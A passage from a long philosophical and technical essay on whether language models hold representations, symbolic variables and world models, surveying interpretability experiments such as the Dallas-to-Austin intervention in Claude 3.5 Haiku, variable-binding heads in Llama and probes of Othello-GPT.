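This passes Harding's first test convincingly, because the directions worked on new kinds of impossibility. The evidence that the model uses the directions is weaker. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the directions might play no part in what a model does, and offer what they call preliminary evidence that adding them to the activations steers the text it writes. The third test requires finding cases in which a model put an event in the wrong category and correcting them, which they did not do.

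In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at giving improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from its brake than from some unlikely person. The association between "brake" and "car" seems to outweigh the impossibility. If a model's activations separate the two kinds of event but its predictions don't, the model makes little use of the distinction in those predictions. It might still use the distinction elsewhere, such as when someone asks whether an event could happen.

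### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an intervention on an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and completed it with "Austin". A person might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The word "Texas" was not in the prompt or the answer.

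To look for the intermediate step, the researchers trained a second network, whose units are easier to label, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. They then traced which units contributed to which. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to activate units that promote the word "Austin". A weaker path led directly from the Dallas units to the Austin units.

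Next they took the units that were active for California in a similar prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they turned the Texas units off and these California units on, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they swapped in the units for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta", and with those for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others.

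The intervention meets the second test well, because the answer changed exactly as it should if the label "Texas" is right. It also bears on the third test, because it shows that a wrong value in the middle would make the model answer as if Dallas were in another state, although Harding's test corrects an error and this experiment created one. Ramsey's challenge is also easier to meet here than in the thermostat's case, because the internal state is an intermediate result that one step produces and the next turns into a capital, whichever place it stands for.

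But nothing in the experiment settles what the middle state is about. Each theory of content relies on a further fact.

| Theory | What the middle state is about | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor's causal conditions | Perhaps nothing definite, since "Dallas", "Houston" and "Texas" can each set it off | Whether one of these links is basic and the others depend on it |
| Functions from predicting text | On Butlin's 2021 view, the word "Texas" and how texts use it | Whether tracking the place itself was an efficient way to predict text |
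| Functions from later training | The state of Texas | Whether that training rewarded correct answers about American geography |
| Structural correspondence | A position among cities, states and capitals | Whether the model succeeds because it matches the map or because it matches patterns in text |
| Inferential role | Whatever fits its role in the model's inferences | Whether it also leads to the right conclusions about Texan borders, laws and governors |

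The swap would have had the same result whichever row is right. Titus could also accept the result and still ask whether the Texas units track a place or a cluster of words that occur together. But the swap does count against a simpler statistical explanation, on which the model goes from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" purely by association. Changing an internal state that corresponds to neither the question nor the answer made the model give the appropriate capital.

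The example is also one of the clearer ones. The researchers estimated that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their simplest example is a tiny network that copies a number from its input to its output. It has three inner units. The first holds the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. The third also holds the input, and it is the one that the output uses:

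output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

With an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher thinks the number is stored along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two units. To test this, they run the network on 3 but copy in the value along that direction from the run on 5. The average of the first two units rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so each goes up by 1. The units become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

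The network never used either of those units to copy the number, even though the experiment appears to succeed completely. The researcher used the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models. One safeguard is to check whether each part of the direction both varies with the input and affects the output in ordinary runs.

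Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a state that matters because removing it changes nothing. This can happen when a network contains backup mechanisms. Yetman gives the example of a house that either a grease fire or a lightning strike would have burned down, where preventing only one of them leaves the outcome the same. Because researchers can rerun a network on the same input, they can check for this by removing the suspected causes separately and together.

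A more general difficulty is how researchers match a network to an algorithm. They write down the algorithm, with a variable such as "the state containing the city", and look for a mapping from the network's activations to that variable. They then swap the matching part of the activations between two runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The mapping can be as simple as a direction in activation space or as flexible as a neural network.

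Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can match any algorithm to any network. In one of their experiments, such a mapping got a perfect score on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The result resembles Putnam's argument about rocks and automata, but it is more troubling in that these mappings pass the intervention test, which was supposed to exclude trivial mappings.

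The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, but this assumes that models store information simply, for instance along directions, which may not be true of all information. It also helps to compare the trained network with an untrained copy. If a mapping works equally well on both, we learn nothing from it about what training produced. The experiment on number does well by these standards because it used only linear probes and compared them with random directions. The Dallas experiment used a more elaborate mapping, but the same kind of swap worked for several places.

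### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so researchers don't have to choose a list of properties in advance. In Patchscopes, a method Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher copies an activation vector from one run into another, where the prompt gets a model to put the vector's contents into words. Other tools are language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them.

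Tools that describe activations in words make the problem with large probes worse, because they can add knowledge of their own. Suppose a tool is given the vector for "Dallas" and describes it as being about a city in Texas. The original model may have worked out the state, or the tool may have recognised Dallas and added the state itself. One check is to invent a city, tell only the original model which state it is in, and see whether the tool can name the state. Even an accurate description meets only Harding's first test. To find out whether the model uses the information described, researchers still have to change the activations.

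Anthropic's interpretability team has come to rely more on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text than on complete accounts of its mechanisms, which have proved difficult to obtain. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this translation is proving tractable and that the company runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are a good way to find hypotheses about what a model represents, which researchers can then test by intervening on the model.

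### Yetman's case against lookup alone

Yetman argues that representations explain part of what language models do, because the main alternative explanation fails in some cases. That alternative is that a model looks up stored replies, as Blockhead does. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, and a model that worked this way should also fail on inputs unlike those it has stored.

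Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an inner state to represent something:

- The state carries information about it.
- The system is able to use that information.
- Using it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Harding defines representation relative to a task, whereas Yetman doesn't. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, so having it should explain more than one journey. Yetman also doesn't require that a representation can be wrong. A map that is accurate only about the highways still serves a driver who stays on them, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, so errors in a map don't always explain failure. But Harding requires only that a state can be wrong, and accepts that a wrong state need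 not harm performance. The examples therefore give little reason to drop the requirement, and dropping it makes it harder to distinguish a state that represents something from one that is merely caused by it.

Yetman has two main cases against lookup. In the first, a network trained on the game Othello made legal moves in positions that its training data excluded. In the second, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired a colour's name with its code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired the codes and names at random.

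To test whether the model had memorised a list of colour codes from the internet, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. The new list was unlikely to appear in the training data, so a model that only looked up stored pairs should have failed, but the model still got 36%. Yetman concludes that the model had learned the structure of the colours and used it to work out where the remaining names belonged.

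A defender of lookup can reply that the table might be approximate. For example, an English–French translator could group words by the pairs of letters they contain. If "kitty" is not in its table, it would still output "chaton", because "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman answers that these groups themselves represent features of the input, so a representational explanation would still be true of the translator. That may be right by Yetman's definition, but it makes the conclusion less impressive. A state that registers the letters "ki" is not very different from the thermostat's strip, and people who compare models to lookup tables could accept representations of that kind and keep most of their view.

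Yetman does not treat flexible behaviour as proof of representation either. Suppose Maha has memorised her drive home from work, and one day she collects her children from school on the way, although she has never driven there from work before. She may have used a map, in her head or on her phone, or tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. We can decide between these explanations only with facts about how she found the way. Probes and interventions provide such facts about language models. The experiments on number and on Dallas support Yetman's conclusion more directly than the colour experiment, which measured only the model's answers.

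The conclusion doesn't rule out lookup, because a model can produce an answer in more than one way at once. In the Dallas experiment, a direct path from Dallas to Austin ran alongside the path through Texas, so the model may have partly retrieved the answer from memory and partly computed it.

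## Do language models compute with symbols?

The Dallas experiment showed that a language model can use an intermediate state to reach its answer. A classical symbol system would also apply the same operation to anything in the right position, as the bracket-counting machine did.

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) distinguishes two styles of computation. A content-specific computation takes particular inputs to particular outputs. For example, a network that labels pictures learns to answer "train" to some images and "cherry" to others, and the right response to a train can't be used to work out the right response to a cherry. A non-content-specific computation applies one principle to all its inputs. For example, writing a word twice is the same operation whatever the word is.

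The distinction applies to the patterns of activity that carry content, not to the lower level, where all of a network's units multiply and add in the same way. Shea doesn't regard content-specific computation as a defect. It is fast after training, though it needs a lot of data and new learning tends to disrupt old learning. He thinks human thought combines both kinds of computation, so finding content-specific steps in a language model would not show that all its steps are content-specific.

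### Systematic behaviour in a made-up language

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument was about representations, and behaviour can be a misleading guide to them. Vegner and colleagues describe an animal study in which an animal saw two identical shapes and then had to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Some animals succeeded by responding to how varied each set of items was, without reasoning about the relation between them. Tests can also underestimate a system. Networks did much better on one test of sentence meaning after researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the required answers.

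In 1994, Hadley proposed a way to grade such tests. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words when each word appears in a grammatical position it occupied in training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training, as people can.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a network the same task. In a made-up language, some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. With English words in place of the invented ones, the operations were:

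- "red thrice" means red, red, red
- "red surround blue" means red, blue, red
- "red after blue" means blue, red

Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and then wrote out the coloured circles that 10 new instructions called for. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so using it with an operation required a new combination. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time overall, and 72.5% when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples.

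The network was an ordinary transformer, which Lake and Baroni trained by meta-learning on small languages with randomly generated rules. Each input combined examples from one language with a new instruction. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the network had to work out each language's rules from the examples in the input.

The most successful run got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. When Lake and Baroni sampled from its probabilities instead, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as producing exactly one circle for every word. The shared mistakes are less impressive than the accuracy, because Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The researchers concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

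### Where the network fails

In 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the original examples, generated 100 random instructions, and tried each one with every pairing of invented words and colours. The network solved 51 of the instructions perfectly under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

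Changing one colour word in an instruction could make the network fail. It could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the answer is three blue circles followed by red, blue and red. Its accuracy on this instruction also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the examples. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised the accuracy for every colour, but yellow still reached only 41%, compared with 76% for red. A system that applied a rule to whatever colour it received should be no less accurate with yellow.

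Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or even one that meant "repeat once". A limited memory can't explain the failure to learn "repeat once". When they trained new networks without any rules of length four, those networks could not reliably learn such rules, although they had been trained on shorter and longer ones.

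In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni used for validation had a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, if the specific words and colours are ignored. The network might therefore have succeeded partly by recognising familiar combinations. In the language it handled worst, it answered only 41% of the instructions correctly and tended to treat the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

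One reply is that people are imperfectly systematic too. They got about a fifth of the original answers wrong, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from a network meant to resemble them. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that someone can have an ability without always exercising it. A bad experience with someone called Bill might affect how a person responds to a sentence about Bill, but it wouldn't show that the person lacks the grammar to understand it.

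The reply explains the number of errors better than their pattern. A tired person might well lose track of a long instruction, but it would be surprising if someone who could repeat a circle three or five times could not learn to repeat it four times. But nobody has given people the new instructions, so the comparison rests partly on what seems obvious about how people would do.

These failures also come from a small network trained on a single kind of task. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4, a language model with much broader training, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to current models. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model had a structure that explained its success, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out.

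### Variables in Llama

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for Llama3-70B, an open language model. They gave it short sequences that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, with tokens chosen at random. A prompt might be:

*lamp road lamp / fish seven fish / cloud tin …*

The right continuation is "cloud". The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. After two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that together produce the answer.

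1. **Turning tokens into variables.** In the early layers, heads at the last word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. From the second "lamp", they attend to the first. What they pass on is mainly the matching word's place in the example, rather than the word itself. The result works as a variable, A, which is the same for "lamp" and "fish".
2. **Continuing the pattern.** In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each complete example, where the variable is now available. They predict that the next variable is A too.
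3. **Fetching the value.** In later layers, other heads find the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "cloud", and promote it as the next token.

Researchers already knew that transformers contain simpler "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The heads that continue the pattern over variables are largely different. Across all the model's heads, scores for the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.13.

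This account is difficult to test because a variable and its value usually change together. Yang and colleagues separated them by copying activations from two other prompts into the model's run on the original.

| Prompt | Right answer | Effect on the original prompt if the copied activations carry the variable | Effect if they carry the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: lamp road lamp / fish seven fish / cloud tin | cloud | – | – |
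| Different variable: road lamp lamp / seven fish fish / tin cloud | cloud | Answer changes to "tin" | Answer stays "cloud" |
| Different token: lamp road lamp / fish seven fish / tin cloud | tin | Answer stays "cloud" | Answer changes to "tin" |

The prompt with a different variable has the same right answer as the original, and each complete example still ends in the same word, but "lamp" now matches the middle word instead of the first. If a head's output represents the word "lamp", copying it should not change the model's answer. If the output represents the variable, the model should switch to the ABB pattern and answer "tin".

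The results matched the account. Copying from the prompt with a different variable had an effect in the early layers at the last word of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. Copying from the prompt with a different token had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. An intervention can work through a pathway that a model doesn't normally use, so Yang and colleagues also removed the heads they had identified. The probability of the right answer quickly fell towards zero. They had to remove almost all the other heads in the same layers to lower it as much.

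The variables are only partly abstract. Outputs of the early and middle heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but they also retained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues therefore think the model probably approximates the three steps. The variables are also very simple. "A" may mean little more than "the word in the first place", which is a pointer to a location. Pointers are a standard tool of symbolic computing, but a system can have them without having a grammar for building thoughts.

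### Varied data instead of a special design

A transformer seems well suited to this kind of mechanism because its attention heads compare tokens, and the information they compare is separate from the information they pass on. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether this design is responsible for the mechanism. They trained networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one complete example followed by two tokens.

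Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of test prompts on which shifting a network's activations makes it give exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. To find the shift, they averaged the activations at the last token of the example over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference should reflect the rule and not any particular token. They then used it to shift the activations for new ABA prompts toward ABB, and did the reverse for new ABB prompts.

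| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two rules | 95% with ten rules |
| Share of tokens that had only one role in training | Near 0% when all tokens did | 98% when none did |

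The low figure for 200 prompts is unsurprising, since those networks never learned to handle new prompts. The experiment on roles is more informative because it showed that networks with the same behaviour had different mechanisms. When every token appeared only as A or only as B, a network could solve the task by learning each token's role separately, which is a content-specific solution. As the share of such tokens rose, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing, but accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near 100%.

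Li and Webb revealed the difference in mechanism by reversing the roles, which tests strong systematicity in Hadley's sense. Networks that had learned fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed even if no token had ever appeared in its new role.

The transformer's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed one feature at a time, for instance by making each head use the same vector for comparing tokens and for passing on information. Two of the three altered designs still had a flip rate of 100%, and the other averaged about 90%. They then trained plain multilayer networks, which have no attention heads and take in the whole sequence at once. These had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though they needed roughly twice as many training steps to master the task. Results were similar on a task that required networks to link names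 with descriptions ("Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", followed by "tall").

A high flip rate is weaker evidence of symbols than it may seem. It shows that a network stores the rule separately enough from the tokens for one shift to work on all of them, but with only two rules, a two-position switch would be enough to produce a high flip rate. Li and Webb's transformers also reproduced only the first of the three steps found in Llama. To apply the rule, they rotated their activations so that the right token ended up where the output layers could read it. How the plain networks carry out the task is still unknown.

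The experiments help answer whether training might favour solutions that treat all names alike, a question the dispute over systematicity left open. It does when the data are varied enough to make treating each name separately hard. Network size matters too. On a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a network with about 86 million weights first learned a solution with a flip rate of 0%, and the rate rose only much later in training. A network with about half a million weights already had a flip rate of 96% when it first mastered the task, presumably because it had less room for a solution based on particular tokens.

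### Following variables through a program

ABA sequences need only two roles. Computer programs use many variables, and the value of one can depend on another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on 17-line programs in which each line but the last gave a variable either a number or the value of an earlier variable. The last line asked for the value of one variable. In a shortened example, the program is:

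*k = 2, b = 7, j = k, w = j, what is w?*

The answer is 2, because w takes its value from j and j takes its value from k. The line about b is a distraction. The programs required between one and four such steps.

Training went through three phases. At first the network learned only that the answer had to be a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began giving the number on the first line or, in some cases, the second. This was often right because long chains tended to start near the top of a program. Much later the network learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9% on programs outside its training data.

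Wu and colleagues traced how the trained network finds an answer by changing the number at the start of the chain and copying activations from the changed program into the original, one position at a time. In the example, they might change "k = 2" to "k = 5" and see where copying made the network answer 5. In many programs, the number moved through the later lines of the chain over successive layers before it reached the question. One attention head took part in two successive steps, which suggests that the network uses similar representations for both. In programs with four steps, the researchers lost track of the number partway, so this account is incomplete for the longest chains.

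They also found that numbers and variable names occupied separate parts of the activations. Swapping only the part for numbers between two programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence for role-filler independence, one of the six marks of a language of thought, because a researcher can change either a role or its filler without changing the other.

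The network kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the early layers usually moved the number straight to the end of the program instead of along the chain. The mechanism for following chains took over when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. A network can therefore answer two similar questions correctly by different methods, only one of which has the structure a classicist would look for.

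### Syllogisms about letters and about pilots

Arbitrary letters and tokens make it easy to treat all contents alike. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) examined what happens when the contents are familiar. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B.

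Changing activations and tracing the effects showed that the model starts with the wrong answer. Some heads match "all A are" to its earlier occurrence and promote B, which followed it there. Other heads detect that B occurs twice in the premises, and a further head then suppresses it. With B suppressed, later heads promote C.

This process works for any letters, so it is largely independent of content. But the model avoids repeating a term instead of combining the two premises, which is what a logician's rule does. The two methods could easily give different answers. For example, "All A are B. All C are B" doesn't settle whether all A are C, but a model that only suppressed the repeated term might still answer "C".

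Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. Some arguments had true premises, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal". Others had at least one false premise, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond". For each kind of argument, they tried removing the heads they had found and, separately, keeping only those heads. Removing them made the model worse in every case. Keeping only them was enough to restore its performance on letters, and largely enough when the premises were true. It was not enough when any premise was false, so something outside the mechanism also affected those answers.

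Kim and colleagues traced part of this to the subject of the argument. In "All A are B. All B are C", the choice between B and C should not depend on A. Replacing A with another letter made almost no difference on average. When the terms were ordinary words, replacing the subject reduced the model's preference for the right answer, though the size of the reduction varied widely between arguments. They conclude that other attention heads, which carry world knowledge, interfere with the mechanism.

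Newer models did better despite this interference. Llama-3.2-1B was right 100% of the time with letters, 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 100%, 99% and 90% of the time. People also reason worse when an argument conflicts with their beliefs, so the interference doesn't distinguish models from people, but it is evidence against the idea that either follows only the form of an argument.

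### Implementation or approximation

Connectionists have disagreed about whether networks replace symbols, implement them or approximate them. Of these views, replacement fits these mechanisms worst. In Llama, patterns that stand for a variable, rather than for any word that fills it, guide the next step, and the network that Wu and colleagues trained stores names separately from values. An account based only on associations between particular words would not explain why an intervention on one prompt has the same effect on many others.

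The program-following network comes closest to implementing classical symbols. Chalmers requires an implementation to give the same outputs as the symbolic procedure for the same inputs, and this network very nearly does so within the range of its training. Its shortcut for the first line is a weak objection, because a programmer could add a similar shortcut to an ordinary symbolic program. But this network learned only short programs, so its success is little evidence of how often a general language model works the same way.

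Language models are better described as approximating computation with symbols, because the variables in Llama retain traces of the words and knowledge of the world affects the syllogism mechanism in GPT-2. Errors could test this description further. If it is right, the 5% of sequences that Llama gets wrong should tend to contain certain words, such as those with strong associations that compete with the pattern.

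Chalmers thinks language models arguably have structure without symbolic computation, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The rotation that Li and Webb found resembles the change of sign that turned "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" in Smolensky's tensor products. Both rearrange roles by operating on the whole pattern, without extracting its parts. A classicist can still say the rotation implements a simple rule about A and B, since it gives the right outputs. The case for a symbolic description is stronger in Llama, where different groups of heads correspond to different steps of a symbolic procedure and researchers can interfere with each step separately.

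Goodale and Mascarenhas could accept all these mechanisms and still deny that networks explain systematicity by default. Networks trained on varied data were systematic, while those trained on narrow data handled familiar prompts perfectly but failed when words changed places. Explaining a network's systematicity therefore requires describing its training, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation based on the architecture of the mind. The explanation from training is no less informative, since it predicts which networks will be systematic.

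The evidence is weakest for logical operators. GPT-2 Medium reached 60% accuracy on only four of the fifteen valid forms of syllogism that Kim and colleagues tested, and none of the four contains a negation. On arguments of the form "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are C", it preferred the correct final term, C, to B only 4% of the time. A classical system would need a symbol for "no" that made the same contribution in every argument, and none of these experiments has found one.

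## Do language models hold coherent models of a domain?

In the Dallas experiment, a single inner state linked a question to its answer. Finding one's way around a city takes many inner states that fit together, which researchers call a world model. They use the term for structures of very different strength, as three imaginary taxi drivers illustrate. Ana has a map in her head that is accurate enough to guide her turns. Ben's map is also coherent, meaning that when two routes end at the same corner, he treats it as one corner with the same turns available. Chloe can also plan with her map by trying out routes in her head before she starts the car.

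Millière and Buckner require only what Ana has for a minimal world model, and treat coherence and planning as further demands. Most theories of content require less than Chloe has. Dretske's and Millikan's theories don't require a map, since a single state in a frog can represent a fly without being part of one. Structural theories require a map that guides behaviour, because the behaviour's success has to depend on the map matching what it represents. Inferential role semantics requires some coherence, since a state that leads to different conclusions depending on irrelevant details has no stable inferential role. Interpretationism does too, because ascribing beliefs about the streets to an incoherent driver does little to predict what the driver will do.

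Under all of these theories, a system's states can represent things even if the system doesn't plan. But Fodor's original argument for a language of thought explained decisions as comparisons between the consequences of possible actions. A system that never looks ahead doesn't make decisions in that sense.

### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-studied example comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far from the one played.

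In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, and the network started with a random vector for each square. Neither the data nor these vectors specified which squares were neighbours, or that there was a board. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

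The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers, because later layers could still use remaining information about the original board.

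The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. If its predictions had stayed the same, it would have made 2.68. It made even fewer errors, 0.06, on boards that no legal game could produce, so it can't have been recalling positions from its training.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe with a hidden layer might have computed the board state itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding the probe's directions to the activations changed the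 predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method had, with 0.10 errors per position. These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

Some of the board is easy to read from the list of moves without any network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a simple classifier which ignored all changes of colour was right about roughly 80% of squares. He treats this as a floor and asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

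share of gap closed = (probe's score − floor) / (best possible score − floor)

A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap. A linear probe for black and white scores only 74%, which is below the floor, so it is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. Othello-GPT's internal states are a strong example of a map that guides behaviour, because they match the board and changing them changes the model's moves accordingly.

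### Many small rules

A person given the list of moves would probably replay the game, turning over discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It seems to apply many rules in parallel instead.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 already have discs on them, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. The rule applies only to those squares, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

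Singh and colleagues tried to describe every neuron by a short rule about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the eight layers. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the network's probability for the move fell by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with only 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The effect is specific to the pattern but incomplete, so other mechanisms must contribute.

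The network may predict legal moves partly through a shortcut that bypasses its representation of the board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. But changing the network's representation of a square late in the game still changed its predictions appropriately. The network therefore seems to use both methods, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had two paths from Dallas to Austin.

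Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by the 58th move. They also found that linear probes on its activations could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and moves onto an occupied square from moves that trapped no discs. A measure that requires no labels, based on how far the activations shift between moves, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They leave open whether the network uses this information.

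Millière and Buckner take the local rules as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a single, globally consistent algorithm. This counts against a classical description, in which one operation handles every case of the same form. The network may still represent the squares, because a collection of local rules can produce a correct board. The local rules also don't show that the network's behaviour is incoherent. Showing that would require a different kind of test.

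### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map of the real world rather than of a game like Othello, which has 64 squares and exact rules. They used probes to predict the location or date associated with a name from Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz got much of the same result from simple word vectors. Garg tested how much could be predicted from the spelling of the names alone, using fragments of two to four characters. The names often contain clues, such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County".

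| What the probe predicted | Score from spelling | Score from Llama-2-70B | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Locations in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Locations in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

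The activations clearly contain information about countries and dates that the spelling doesn't provide. There is almost no such evidence for New York, where a smaller Llama-2 model scored 0.22, worse than spelling alone. The improvement to 0.36 in a larger model could mean that larger models form maps of individual cities, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested they might, but it could also come from better use of clues in the names.

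These scores also don't show whether Llama-2 uses the coordinates. And because the probes read one name at a time, a model could pass this test even if its answers about distances, borders and routes didn't fit on any single map.

### Manhattan from taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed tests for this kind of coherence. They first showed why it isn't enough to check whether a model's next move is legal. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are hardly ever full.

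A better test looks at longer continuations. In a world with fixed rules, two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same futures, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one possible future. This gives two measures:

- **Compression** is how often a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, with the same destination.
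- **Distinction** is how well a model separates two different situations. Its precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real, and its recall is the share of real differences that it draws.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The street network had 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". Some models were trained only on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and others on random walks through the streets.

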